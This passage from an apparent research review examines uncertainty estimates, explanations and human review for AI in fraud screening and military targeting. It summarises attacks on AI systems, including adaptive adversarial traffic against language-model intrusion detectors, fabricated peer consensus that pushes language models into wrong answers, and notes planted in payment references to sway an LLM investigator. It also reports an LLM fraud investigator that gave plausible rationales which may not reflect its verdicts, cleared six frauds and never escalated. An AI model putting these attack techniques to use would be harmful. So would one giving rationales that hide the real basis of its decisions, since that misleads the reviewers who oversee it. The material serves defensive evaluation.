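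The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases on which the system acts. Suppose coverage is 90% and the system acts only when the prediction set has a single label, which happens in 40% of cases. If all the misses are among those cases, a quarter of the automatic decisions are wrong.

One repair is to set a separate threshold for each label, using only past cases with that label. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, tried this on network traffic. With a single threshold, coverage was close to the 95% target overall but only 48% for one rare type of attack and 60% for another. Separate thresholds raised those figures to 98% and 94%, though the prediction sets for the first type became noticeably larger.

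A bank could do the same for each type of fraud it has enough examples of, but not for a type that has no label yet. No general method covers every possible group either. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) cites a proof that exact coverage for each kind of case is impossible without assumptions about the data.

### Drift before any attack

Ordinary changes in the data can also break the guarantee. Siahkali and colleagues set thresholds for 80% coverage on clean pictures, then changed the appearance of new pictures and added noise. As the noise increased, coverage on handwritten digits fell to 72%, then 37%, then 24%. The sets for the noisiest digits contained 0.41 labels on average, so at least 59% were empty. A rule that sends empty sets to a person would have caught most of this failure. The results for the noisiest photographs were more worrying, because coverage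 fell to 30% but the sets still averaged 0.83 labels, so many probably contained a single wrong label.

Siahkali and colleagues also tried a fix that needs no labels for the new pictures. They set a new threshold using the model's own guesses as labels, substituting random labels where the model was unsure. This raised coverage on the noisiest photographs to 78%, with sets averaging almost five of the ten possible labels. On the noisiest digits, coverage reached only 53%.

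Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, studied how drift affects abstention in malware detection. They tested ten Android detectors and four versions of a conformal method over 30 months ending in December 2024. Each month, they retrained the ten detectors on up to 400 newly labelled apps and reset the threshold for abstaining, aiming to send analysts a fixed number of apps.

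For most of the detectors, abstaining lowered the F1 score on the apps they still classified. This can happen when a detector is more unsure of its correct answers than of its errors. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 malicious apps and raises 20 false alarms, which gives an F1 score of 0.80. If it abstains on 40 of the malicious apps it had caught, its score on the rest drops to 0.67. Analysts would then spend their time confirming correct answers, while the 20 missed apps would still go through.

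One method's errors were concentrated among apps that looked typical of the training data, although the method assumes that errors will look unusual. Malware authors who imitate harmless apps could produce this pattern, but the test didn't separate imitation from other drift. The detector with the best F1 score never had the most reliable ranking of its own errors. Recalibrating the probabilities usually doesn't fix the ranking, because it changes their values without reordering the cases.

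Abstaining helped the four conformal versions and one other detector at every workload tested. Conformal methods can therefore be useful even when drift has removed their formal guarantee. But every method's F1 score declined over the 30 months, so none made the detector stable.

### Attacks on coverage

Li's tests go further by simulating an attacker who deliberately changes the traffic. The attacker could change features on his own side of a connection, such as the number of packets he sends. The detectors were language models that Li trained to classify records of network connections, with a coverage target of 95%.

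Random changes were enough to break the ordinary guarantee. Li compared thresholds set from unaltered traffic, from old traffic reweighted to resemble the new, and from traffic altered in the same random way as the test cases. The table shows coverage for the smaller of two limits on the changes.

| Traffic collection | Unaltered | Reweighted | Altered in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 85% | 90% | 95% |
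| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39% | 39% | 95% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9% | 51% | 97% |

Reweighting gives more influence to the old cases that look most like the new ones. It fails when the altered traffic hardly resembles any old traffic, because a few cases then determine the threshold.

Matched calibration, the method in the last column, restored coverage on all three collections, but the resulting sets were not always useful. On CIC-IDS-2018, they contained an average of 4.2 of the five possible labels, which gives an analyst almost no information. On HIKARI-2021, where the model still ranked the true label near the top, most sets had about one label.

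Li then tried an adaptive attacker against matched calibration on CIC-IDS-2018. The attacker could see the probability the detector assigned to the true label, tried 20 changes and kept the most damaging one. Coverage fell to between 87% and 88% with one language model and between 76% and 79% with another, up to 19 points below the target. When attackers instead practised on a substitute, they changed about two thirds of the detector's correct answers on the same collection, but coverage stayed close to 95%. Access to the detector's scores therefore seems to matter a great deal, which is a reason not to show them to outsiders.

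The remaining defence was to remove every input the attacker could change, directly or indirectly. On RT-IoT2022, a detector that used all the inputs was over 99% accurate on ordinary traffic, but its coverage under attack was below 1%. Li retrained it on five inputs that the simulated attacker couldn't reach. None of 180 attempts changed the detector's input, so coverage was the same with and without an attack. Accuracy on ordinary traffic fell by 7 to 14 percentage points.

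That result is an exact proof about a simulated attacker, and it applies to a real one only if he can't change the inputs the simulation put out of reach. One of those five inputs was the duration of the connection, which a real attacker could presumably lengthen by waiting. Others described the server's replies, which he may be able to influence by changing what he requests. The 180 failed attempts confirm that the simulation followed its own rules, but they aren't evidence about what an intruder can do.

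Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied matched calibration when the attack's strength is unknown. They set the threshold on images altered by up to the usual 8 steps out of 255, then attacked new images with strengths from 2 to 14 steps. For an undefended image classifier with a 90% target, coverage fell gradually from 93% under the weakest attack to 85% under the strongest, so the defender doesn't need to guess the strength exactly. But the prediction sets contained about eight of the ten possible labels.

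Adversarial training made the sets much smaller. A model trained against 8-step attacks produced sets of fewer than three labels on average and kept its coverage between 90% and 92%. A model trained against 12-step attacks had 90% coverage when the attack matched the 8 steps used for the threshold, but only 71% under the weakest attack, which a real opponent could choose. This model may have learned too narrowly from the single attack method used throughout.

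Attackers can also distort a system's stated confidence without changing its answers, and therefore its accuracy. Ledda and colleagues found that models with adversarial training resist this better too. They also describe the opposite attack, which raises the system's uncertainty on many cases to overwhelm human reviewers. If a gang made the invented bank's screen abstain on 10,000 more payments a day, reviewers would need another 500 hours a day to check them.

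### When other models supply the pressure

Hu and Su attacked four openly available language models without changing the multiple-choice questions they had to answer. They set a threshold for 90% coverage while each model answered alone, then showed the models a fabricated conversation in which several other participants all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell to 73.9%. When the participants disagreed or were right, it rose slightly above 90%.

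Reweighting can't help here, because the questions are the same as before and only the models' probabilities have changed. A government might be able to mount a similar attack on an AI forecaster that reads the news by planting several stories that agree with each other.

Coverage fell more on some questions than on average. Hu and Su pooled the four models into one system and looked at questions on which it had low confidence but its sets still usually contained the right answer. Coverage of those questions fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was 76%. An attacker could do similar damage with less effort by pressuring only the tenth of questions on which the system was least confident, which he could identify without knowing the right answers. This cut coverage of those questions from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

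The researchers also rebuilt the rule from *From Debate to Decision*, which acts on a single label and otherwise escalates. When pressure had turned the pooled system's best answer from right to wrong, the rule stopped most of the errors, acting on the wrong answer in 12% of cases. With the largest single model tested, it acted on the wrong answer in 71%. The 12% figure is imprecise because each test contained only about 64 such questions.

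An operator might notice a broad attack from the workload. Without pressure, the rule sent about 55% of cases to people instead of acting on its own, and with pressure on every question it sent 91%. Pressure on a chosen tenth of the questions would hardly change the workload, particularly because many of them would have gone to a person anyway.

Using pressured answers to set the threshold brought overall coverage back to 90%, but it made the sets so large that the system acted on its own in fewer than 4% of cases. Raising the coverage target from 90% to 95% reduced wrong actions from 12% to 2%, but the system acted on its own in fewer than 3% of the pressured cases. A bank that adopted either repair would have to hire enough people to do most of the work the system was supposed to take over.

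### What a defender has to know

The remedies depend on different knowledge about the opponent, and this matters more than their scores in any one test.

| Remedy | What the operator must know or have | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | An estimate that is high for the opponent's successful cases | Reviewers' time |
| Matched calibration | How the opponent alters cases, well enough to imitate it | Larger sets |
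| Restricted inputs | Which inputs the opponent can't change, even indirectly | Accuracy on ordinary cases |
| Online adjustment | The true labels, soon after each decision | Delay, and protection of the average only |

Online adjustment changes the threshold as results come in. For a 90% target, the system could loosen the threshold by nine small steps after every miss and tighten it by one step after every hit. The threshold can stay within a normal range only if the loosening and tightening balance, which happens when one case in ten is a miss. The method therefore requires no assumptions about how the opponent behaves. Hu and Su list it among the defences that still need testing against their attack.

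The labels are difficult to get. If complaints take 30 days, the invented bank will process 30 million payments before it can respond to the first miss. The method also controls only the long-run average, so an opponent can get a miss on the one payment he cares about and accept hits on nine others.

Matched calibration suits a bank that has already seen a trick and can generate more examples of it, but it is least useful when a trick is new. Restricted inputs require the bank to know what an opponent can change, which is easier to find out than what he will change and stays true for longer. They are therefore the best basis for a guarantee when the bank can accept lower accuracy. Abstention is worth adding either way, as long as the bank doesn't assume that the model will be uncertain about fraud.

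### Whether a false assurance is worse than none

A critic could accept all of this and still conclude that banks and armies would be safer without formal guarantees. Someone who reads "90% coverage" may cut back on other checks, and Herzog and colleagues warn that errors which pass such a filter create "a false sense of security". Experiments on reviewers can measure how much less people check when they see a confidence figure. If they check less at all, the harm will be greatest where an opponent has made the figure wrong.

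The benefit may also be smaller than it looks. Simple cut-offs did about as well as conformal prediction in the debate experiment, so the conformal method mainly added the guarantee and a shortlist for the reviewer. If an opponent breaks exchangeability, the guarantee no longer holds, and the bank is left with an ordinary cut-off presented as if it were guaranteed.

A stated guarantee may be wrong, but it has assumptions one can check. An expert's "I'm fairly sure" or a vendor's "highly reliable" may be just as wrong and is much harder to disprove. Some of the checking can happen in advance. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) gives a certified limit on how far the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction can fall under attack, using networks whose output can change only so much for a given change in the input. The limit holds for attacks of any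 stated size, but the operator still has to judge what size is realistic.

After deployment, the operator can audit coverage directly. Suppose an auditor finds the true answers for 200 randomly chosen cases from a system like Hu and Su's. With 90% coverage, about 180 of the sets should contain the true answer, give or take about four. Pressure on every question would reduce that to about 148, far too low to be chance. Pressure on only the least confident tenth would reduce it to about 172, and roughly one audit in twenty would produce a result that low by chance. If the auditor instead took all 200 cases from the least confident tenth, that pressure would reduce the number from about 184 to 104. The operator can find that group as easily as the attacker can, by ranking cases by the system's confidence without pressure.

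On balance the reply is stronger, but only for organisations that do the audits and break the results down by group. A bank can do this at moderate cost, and a regulator that requires uncertainty estimates should require the audits too. An army can get the true answers for mock targets in exercises, but the enemy chooses his camouflage after the exercise. Feedback from real strikes is so poor that a stated coverage rate for targets is an assumption few people can check.

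## Analyses and tests of machine explanations

An uncertainty estimate can show a reviewer that a prediction is doubtful, but not which facts the prediction depends on. An explanation is supposed to identify those facts so that someone can check them. Whether it does depends largely on how the system produces the explanation.

### Four kinds of explanation

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because a person can follow its whole calculation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts whether the police will arrest someone within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as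 accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool with over 130 inputs.

An algorithm found the rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the accuracy the developer would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

When a model is too complicated to follow, developers can add a post-hoc explanation. One common type, feature attribution, divides responsibility for a score among the inputs. For a held payment, it might assign 30 points to a new device, 20 to a new payee and 5 to the hour. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as "this payment would have gone through if it had been under €500".

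A language model can also explain its verdict in ordinary prose, as a human investigator would. This kind of explanation is the easiest to read, but the model generates it like any other text, and it is not guaranteed to describe how the model reached the verdict.

### What reasons can reveal

One argument for requiring explanations is that they expose shortcuts, proxy features that work only because of a quirk in the data. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that used the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine and had nothing to do with the anatomy shown. She believes an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have made the problem obvious.

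Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, found that a shortcut can make a fraud screen look nearly perfect. The data came from PaySim, a program that simulates mobile-money payments. Of the data set's 6,362,620 payments, 8,213 (0.13%) are fraudulent. Sharma measured average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks fraudulent payments above honest ones. To compute it, one goes down the ranking, records the fraudulent share of the payments so far at each fraudulent payment, and averages those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.001. Sharma's early classifier scored 0.998.

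One of the classifier's inputs was the difference between the amount of a payment and the recorded change in the sender's balance. That difference was less than one currency unit for 99.45% of the fraudulent payments but only 21.3% of the honest ones. The classifier had learned a quirk of how the simulator recorded balances. Real accounts shouldn't show this pattern, because a bank deducts the amount no matter who ordered the payment.

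Sharma found the shortcut without an explanation method. The input predicted fraud suspiciously well, so Sharma counted how often the figures balanced in each group. The classifier could reconstruct the input from the amount and the sender's balances before and after the payment, so Sharma had to delete both balances along with the input, and average precision fell to 0.768.

A feature attribution would probably have ranked the balance difference near the top. But good clues rank near the top too, so somebody would still have needed to know that honest payments ought to balance to recognize the shortcut. Explanations help expose shortcuts when the person reading them knows something about the subject that the data don't show.

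Explanations are supposed to help reviewers with individual cases in the same way. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented military example in which a classifier identifies an enemy vehicle from a camera image. The explanation shows that the classifier focused on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints different kinds of vehicle with the same patterns, so she discounts the identification. Without the explanation, she would have had no reason to think this knowledge was relevant.

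Later in the same scenario, the enemy introduces a new camouflage pattern. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an explanation alone could mislead the analyst, because the classifier has learned nothing meaningful about vehicles with this pattern. They want a high uncertainty estimate to warn her. Their example assumes that the estimate will be high, but one based on softmax confidence, for example, can show low uncertainty on unfamiliar cases.

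Explanations can also help people contest decisions about themselves. Rudin reports that clerks' typing mistakes on the COMPAS form sometimes determine whether a defendant gets bail. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms with only age, sex and prior offences. A defendant can check those three facts himself but can't check the COMPAS score in the same way, although its documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if the vendor published it.

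### How an attribution divides the credit

SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, borrows a rule from game theory called the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the inputs. The method starts from a comparison case, called the baseline, and switches the inputs one at a time to the values in the case it is explaining. It then repeats this with the inputs in every possible order:

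credit for an input = average over all orders of (output just after switching it − output just before).

The credits add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual case and its output for the baseline.

Suppose a screen holds a payment (output 1) if both the device and the payee are new, and otherwise lets it through (output 0). The table shows how the credit for a held payment is split between these two inputs under two baselines.

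| Baseline payment | Input switched first | Credit for new device | Credit for new payee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known device, known payee | Device | 0 | 1 |
| Known device, known payee | Payee | 1 | 0 |
| New device, known payee | Device | 0 | 1 |
| New device, known payee | Payee | 0 | 1 |

The average gives each input half the credit with the first baseline. Switching to the second baseline, while keeping the same payment, screen and formula, gives the new payee all the credit because the baseline payment already came from a new device.

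Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. If the customer asks why the bank held this payment when it lets most payments through, the reasons are the new phone and the payee. If she asks why it held this one when her other payments from the new phone went through, the reason is the payee.

In practice, SHAP usually averages over a reference set of many baseline cases. If 80% of the reference payments came from a new device and went to a known payee, and the other 20% came from a known device and went to a known payee, the device would get 0.1 of the credit and the payee 0.9. Whoever chooses the reference set can therefore change the explanation without altering the model.

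Equal credits also don't show how the inputs work together. A different screen might add half a point for each warning sign and would produce the same half-and-half attribution when compared with an ordinary payment. Removing one sign would halve that screen's score, but it would get the payment past the original screen. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the attribution which screen she has or how easily a thief could get through it.

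Researchers can extend the method to credit combinations of inputs, which makes the explanation exact if it covers large enough combinations. According to Jessica, who writes for a statistics blog at Columbia University, the theorist Ulrike von Luxburg said in a 2023 talk that such guarantees are useful only for simple models, which need little explanation. Ten inputs have 1,023 possible combinations, and 30 have over a billion. A standard attribution reduces all of these to one number per input.

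### When the explainer has something to hide

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt and colleagues, 2022) raises a broader objection. It distinguishes cooperative settings, where the provider and the recipient of an explanation both want the most informative one, from adversarial settings, where their interests conflict. Its standard example of an adversarial setting is a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant who might challenge the refusal. The bank runs the system and has a motive to mislead the applicant.

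Suppose a bank refuses loans only to people who have both a low income and a certain postcode. If the bank explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with better-paid people from the same postcode, it will attribute the refusal entirely to her income. Comparing her with equally poor people from other postcodes would attribute it entirely to her postcode, which might be evidence of discrimination. The bank can choose the first comparison and still report a correctly calculated attribution.

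Bordt and colleagues identify several other choices open to the provider and tested some of them on small public data sets. Four attribution methods applied to the same prediction by the same model gave clearly different results. One gave a lot of credit to the first of twelve inputs, while another ranked the ninth highest. Changing the model can also change the attributions. On a diabetes data set, a linear model and a more complicated one agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their attributions could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient.

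Counterfactuals leave the provider just as much choice. In one test, with a common type of model and 20 inputs about credit applicants, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals. The bank could disclose whichever was least embarrassing. In another test, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision.

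In perhaps the most worrying test, Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses, where it was 96% accurate, and another of the same type on random labels. The SHAP attributions of the two were hard to tell apart, so an attribution can look sensible even when the model has learned nothing.

An examiner who suspects manipulation must be able to submit cases to the system, if only to check that the explanations are related to the decisions. Bordt and colleagues argue that once she can do this, she no longer needs the explanations. For example, she could submit the same loan application with different postcodes and see whether the decision changes. They concede that more research is needed on what such tests can establish, but the tests at least don't depend on the bank's choice of baseline.

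These experiments show what a provider could do, but they don't measure how often providers do it. The objection is also weaker inside a bank, where the developers and the fraud reviewers both want to catch thieves. Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are useful for debugging and in other cooperative settings. A vendor of fraud-screening or targeting software is a harder case, because it wants the system to work but also wants to make the sale.

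Even colleagues with the same aims need to know which baseline an attribution uses. A bank could set the baseline in advance, for instance by always comparing a held payment with the same customer's recent payments. This would remove one source of arbitrariness, though the choice of method and model would remain.

### Whether to give up accuracy for an explanation

Rudin argues for using interpretable models when the stakes are high, instead of explaining complicated ones. A post-hoc explanation that always matched the model could replace it, she argues, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If explanations were wrong for 10% of the invented bank's 10,890 daily alerts, reviewers would read 1,089 misleading explanations a day without knowing which ones were wrong.

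An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs without using the same inputs. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may use only inputs correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. That wouldn't make its scores fair, but someone trying to correct them would need to know which inputs produced them.

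Rudin rejects the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for records with meaningful inputs such as age or number of prior offences. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Interpreting the results helped more than switching algorithms, because it led the team to errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced.

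Rudin's evidence comes partly from her own projects, but it fits Dawes's finding that simple formulas with sensible inputs do very well. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in recognising images, where interpretability is also harder to define. Tomsett and colleagues give this as a reason to keep using neural networks for camera images, sound and other raw data that military analysts use, and to look for ways to make the networks more interpretable.

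Even a small loss of accuracy costs money. If an interpretable screen caught 89% of fraud instead of 90%, with the same false alarms, the invented bank would miss ten more frauds and lose another €760 a day. It might accept that in return for a screen its staff understand. Rudin suggests that organisations introducing a black box, her term for a model that people can't inspect or follow, could be required to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. A buyer could then see what the extra accuracy is worth. She also considers a stronger rule, banning a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well.

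The case for putting accuracy first comes mainly from medicine, where a less accurate diagnosis can kill. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that some authors have called the preference for interpretable systems a possible "lethal prejudice". The history of breast cancer surgery gives their position some support. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a plausible theory held that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. On this view, a good test of whether a treatment works deserves more trust than a plausible explanation of why it works.

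Explanations can also lead people to mistake an association for a cause. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than the general population. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. The prediction was therefore right for patients who received standard care, although it looks like a dangerous error that an interpretable model would have exposed. It would be wrong as a guide to which patients could safely go without that care. People who prioritize accuracy conclude that developers should test a system on the exact decision it will support, and that hospitals should use it only for that decision.

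*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability partly by arguing that clinicians may prefer it to greater accuracy. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* disagrees with Rudin, arguing that even an approximate explanation can improve a user's working understanding of a system. Experiments on users are needed to test whether it also improves decisions. In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

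Kott, Galaitsi and colleagues (2020), in *Cybertrust*, worry that requiring explanations would limit systems to what people can understand. They note that game-playing programs sometimes beat people because they depart from known human strategies. They would instead let users change the inputs and see how the recommendation changes. For instance, someone using a system that recommends cars could vary the buyer's income to see whether it affects the recommendation as much as it should.

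KataGo's superhuman play supports part of their argument, though people could easily understand the ring weakness it missed. Changing the inputs doesn't reliably find such weaknesses. With ten yes-or-no inputs, a given case allows only ten single changes, but there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the dangerous one may involve several changes at once.

An opponent weakens the case for accuracy more than the case for interpretability, because good test results provide little evidence of how a model will handle a trick that nobody has tried. With an interpretable model, a bank can check before any attack which inputs a thief could change and how easily, then drop the ones that are easy to fake.

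This argument rests on reasoning more than on evidence. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that tested such models where interests conflict. Still, a bank with well-organised payment records should probably start with an interpretable model and require a measured gain in accuracy before replacing it. An army that must recognise vehicles in photographs may have no comparable interpretable model, which makes attack tests more important.

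### What a thief can learn from reasons

A bank that explains held payments to its customers also explains them to thieves. Suppose a screen holds payments to new payees if they exceed a secret limit between €0 and €1,024. Without explanations, a thief can find the limit to the nearest euro with ten payments, halving the possible range each time. A counterfactual such as "this payment would have gone through if it had been under €500" reveals the limit after one held payment.

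A numerical attribution can reveal even more. In a rule that adds up weighted inputs, SHAP gives each input a credit equal to its weight multiplied by the difference between the customer's value and the average value in the reference set. If a payment is €300 above average and its amount gets 6 points, each euro adds 0.02 points. A thief who knows the averages can use a single explanation to work out the weight of every input on which his payment differs from them. Working out a rule with complicated interactions would take longer.

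Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, express the damage as a ratio:

price of transparency = designer's cost when users know the rule and respond to it / designer's cost when the rule is secret.

Suppose the hypothetical bank counts only missed frauds as losses, and disclosing its rules raises them from 100 to 450 a day. The ratio of losses under disclosure to losses under secrecy is then 4.5. But the figure of 100 assumes that users can't respond strategically to secret rules. Fraudsters can often find out such rules, so the ratio probably overstates what the bank loses by disclosing them.

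Disclosure can also help the organisation that makes the decisions. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) models a firm that hires applicants, and finds that the firm gains from making its algorithm public under a broad set of conditions. This can happen because applicants who know which qualities the firm values have a reason to improve them. In a summary, Carnegie Mellon University (2022) notes that the model leaves out other reasons for secrecy, such as privacy and competition.

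Rudin makes a similar reply to the worry about gaming. She argues that if people can game a system, its designers probably chose the wrong measures, and that a better credit score should mean someone has become a better borrower. This is reasonable for credit and hiring, but a thief would try to remove the traces of fraud that a payment screen detects. Her three rules for predicting arrests are hard to game for a different reason. People can't change their age or erase prior offences, and the courts want them to avoid new ones.

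Designers can also account for disclosure when they first build a rule. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) estimate how hard each kind of behaviour is to manipulate and build a rule that stays stable when everyone knows it. In a large field experiment in Kenya, such rules did better than standard ones. This is stronger evidence than a simulation with invented values for that difficulty, because real people decided how to respond. However, a bank would have trouble estimating how hard manipulation is for a criminal gang, which has no reason to reveal this.

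The simplest response to the problem is to show reviewers more than customers. Bordt and colleagues distinguish an examiner who can only submit cases from one who can also inspect the code and training data. A bank could set similar levels of access, giving its reviewers the full attribution and an outside examiner the model itself, while telling customers only the general reason for a hold. Thieves would then learn the details only through a leak or a bribe. Li's simulated attacks on network-traffic detectors are another reason to limit access.

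This secrecy harms honest customers, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons. The bank can reduce the problem by naming a fact that the customer can confirm or correct, such as an unfamiliar device, without giving its weight or the limit that triggers a hold. A thief who has just used an unfamiliar device learns very little from that message. An applicant who is refused a loan has a stronger claim to details than a customer whose payment is held, since she may need to know what to change and the bank has less to fear from her.

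### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

A language model can write a convincing rationale for a wrong answer. After removing the shortcut from the PaySim data, Sharma tested Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model from 2024, as a fraud investigator. Sharma chose 60 payments, half of them fraudulent, that a fraud classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8. For each one, the model could look up the payment's details, the classifier's score with its five largest SHAP attributions, the links between accounts, and how closely the payment resembled known fraudulent and honest payments. It then had to choose "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and write a rationale.

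The investigator was right in 39 cases (65.0%). Calling a payment fraudulent whenever the classifier's score was at least 0.5 was right in 43 (71.7%). The two disagreed in eight cases: the investigator corrected the classifier in two and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in six. If neither were better, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the investigator was worse. But it gives no reason to think that the extra step helped.

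The direction of the errors is more worrying than their number. In all eight disagreements, the classifier leaned towards fraud and the investigator cleared the payment. Six of these reversals were wrong, so the investigator would have let six frauds through, with a coherent rationale for each.

One of them was a withdrawal of 411,566.70 through an account that had received money from nine different senders. The classifier put the probability of fraud at 0.677. In the rationale, the investigator called this score "the strongest piece of evidence" and acknowledged that nine senders might be suspicious, but cleared the payment because the nearest honest example was closer than the nearest fraudulent one (distances of 0.014 and 0.072). A thief who learned of this habit could try to make his payments resemble ordinary ones on the features used to calculate the distance.

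A reviewer can check whether the facts in this rationale are accurate, but not whether they led to the verdict. The investigator cited the distance to honest examples in all eight disagreements, which suggests that it relied on that evidence. But it might also have reached the verdict for some other reason and then picked evidence that fitted. Its remark about the strongest evidence was a poor guide to its decision, since it then decided the other way.

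A rationale is faithful if it reflects what drove the output. Researchers can test this by changing the evidence. For the withdrawal, they could swap the two distances, leave everything else the same and run the investigation again several times. If the verdict stayed the same, the distances probably weren't the real reason for it. Sharma evaluated only one run, so the transcripts can't show whether the rationale was faithful.

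A test can also add information that should be irrelevant, such as a note that a colleague thinks the payment is honest. Suppose the note changes 20 out of 100 verdicts but appears in the rationale in only five of those 20 cases. In the other 15, a reviewer would read a rationale that omits what changed the verdict. This kind of test matters for security because an opponent may be able to plant such a note in a payment reference or an email.

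A rationale can pass these tests and still be wrong. If the distances did drive the verdict on the withdrawal, the investigator's stated reason was the real one, but it still let a fraud through. Sharma kept the full transcripts, which made it possible to find the pattern behind the errors. The written record was therefore useful for improving the system, even though it was a poor guide to individual verdicts.

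The investigator also had no independent evidence. Everything it could look up came from the same payment data or from the classifier, so it was much like a human reviewer who only rereads the inputs. It could have escalated any of the 60 cases to a person but never did. Sharma therefore devised a rule that sends a case to a person when the investigator disagrees with a classifier score of at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule would have sent two of the investigator's six wrong reversals to a person, and no other cases, but Sharma wrote it after seeing those 60 cases.

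## Experiments on people who review predictions

A reviewer who rejects a wrong prediction prevents an error, but one who rejects a right prediction causes one. Whether review helps therefore depends on how often the system is wrong to begin with. Suppose the decision is yes or no and both kinds of error cost the same. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of its right outputs that she wrongly overrides. Then

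error rate after review = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *o*,

which is lower than *e* only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *o*.

The table applies this to two invented reviewers. The sceptical one corrects 60% of the system's errors and overrides 5% of its right answers. The trusting one corrects 20% and overrides 1%.

| System's error rate | After the sceptical reviewer | After the trusting reviewer |
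|---|---|---|
| 5%, on an ordinary day | 6.75% | 4.95% |
| 40%, under attack | 19% | 32.6% |

The sceptical reviewer does more harm than good whenever the system is wrong less than about 7.7% of the time. Reviewers form their habits mostly when no one is attacking the system. At a 5% error rate, about 61% of her overrides are mistakes, so if she learns the outcomes, she will probably start to trust the system more. That is reasonable given her experience, but it leaves her badly prepared for an attack. The table also assumes that she spots errors caused by an opponent as easily as ordinary ones, which is optimistic if the opponent's trick fools people too.

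*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining the two improved performance where people were better than the AI and reduced it where the AI was better.

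This fits the condition above, because a reviewer who is more accurate than the system has plenty of its errors to correct. It is also a weaker argument against review than it looks, because doing better than the combination requires knowing whether the person or the AI is more accurate and letting that one decide alone. A bank may know which is more accurate on last year's payments, but not on a day when fraudsters might have found a way around its screen.

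### Three fraud analysts and one retailer

The experiments closest to a bank's problem used three working fraud analysts and real purchases from a large online retailer. The retailer's model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves purchases that score below 500, about 82% of the total, and rejects those above 617, about 3%. Analysts review the rest, looking at the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account.

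In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts received more information in stages. They judged 200 purchases from the purchase data alone, then 200 with the model's score added. They then judged 300 with each of three kinds of feature attribution, including SHAP. Each kind listed the six inputs that had contributed most to the score. Half the purchases in every stage were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

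The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone and 51% with the score. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%. The analysts took 60 seconds per purchase with the data alone, 45 with the score and 43 to 50 with explanations.

The score seems to have misled the analysts, and the explanations seem to have partly offset this, but the evidence is thin. A drop as large as the one from 62% to 51% would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and the gain from explanations wasn't statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score may have misled the analysts because they saw only purchases on which the model was unsure.

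*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment in a more realistic setting and reached different conclusions. The same three analysts now judged 500 purchases from the same retailer in each condition. Fraud made up 15% of these purchases, which is its real share among the purchases that analysts review. The analysts could also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, who would investigate further or phone the customer.

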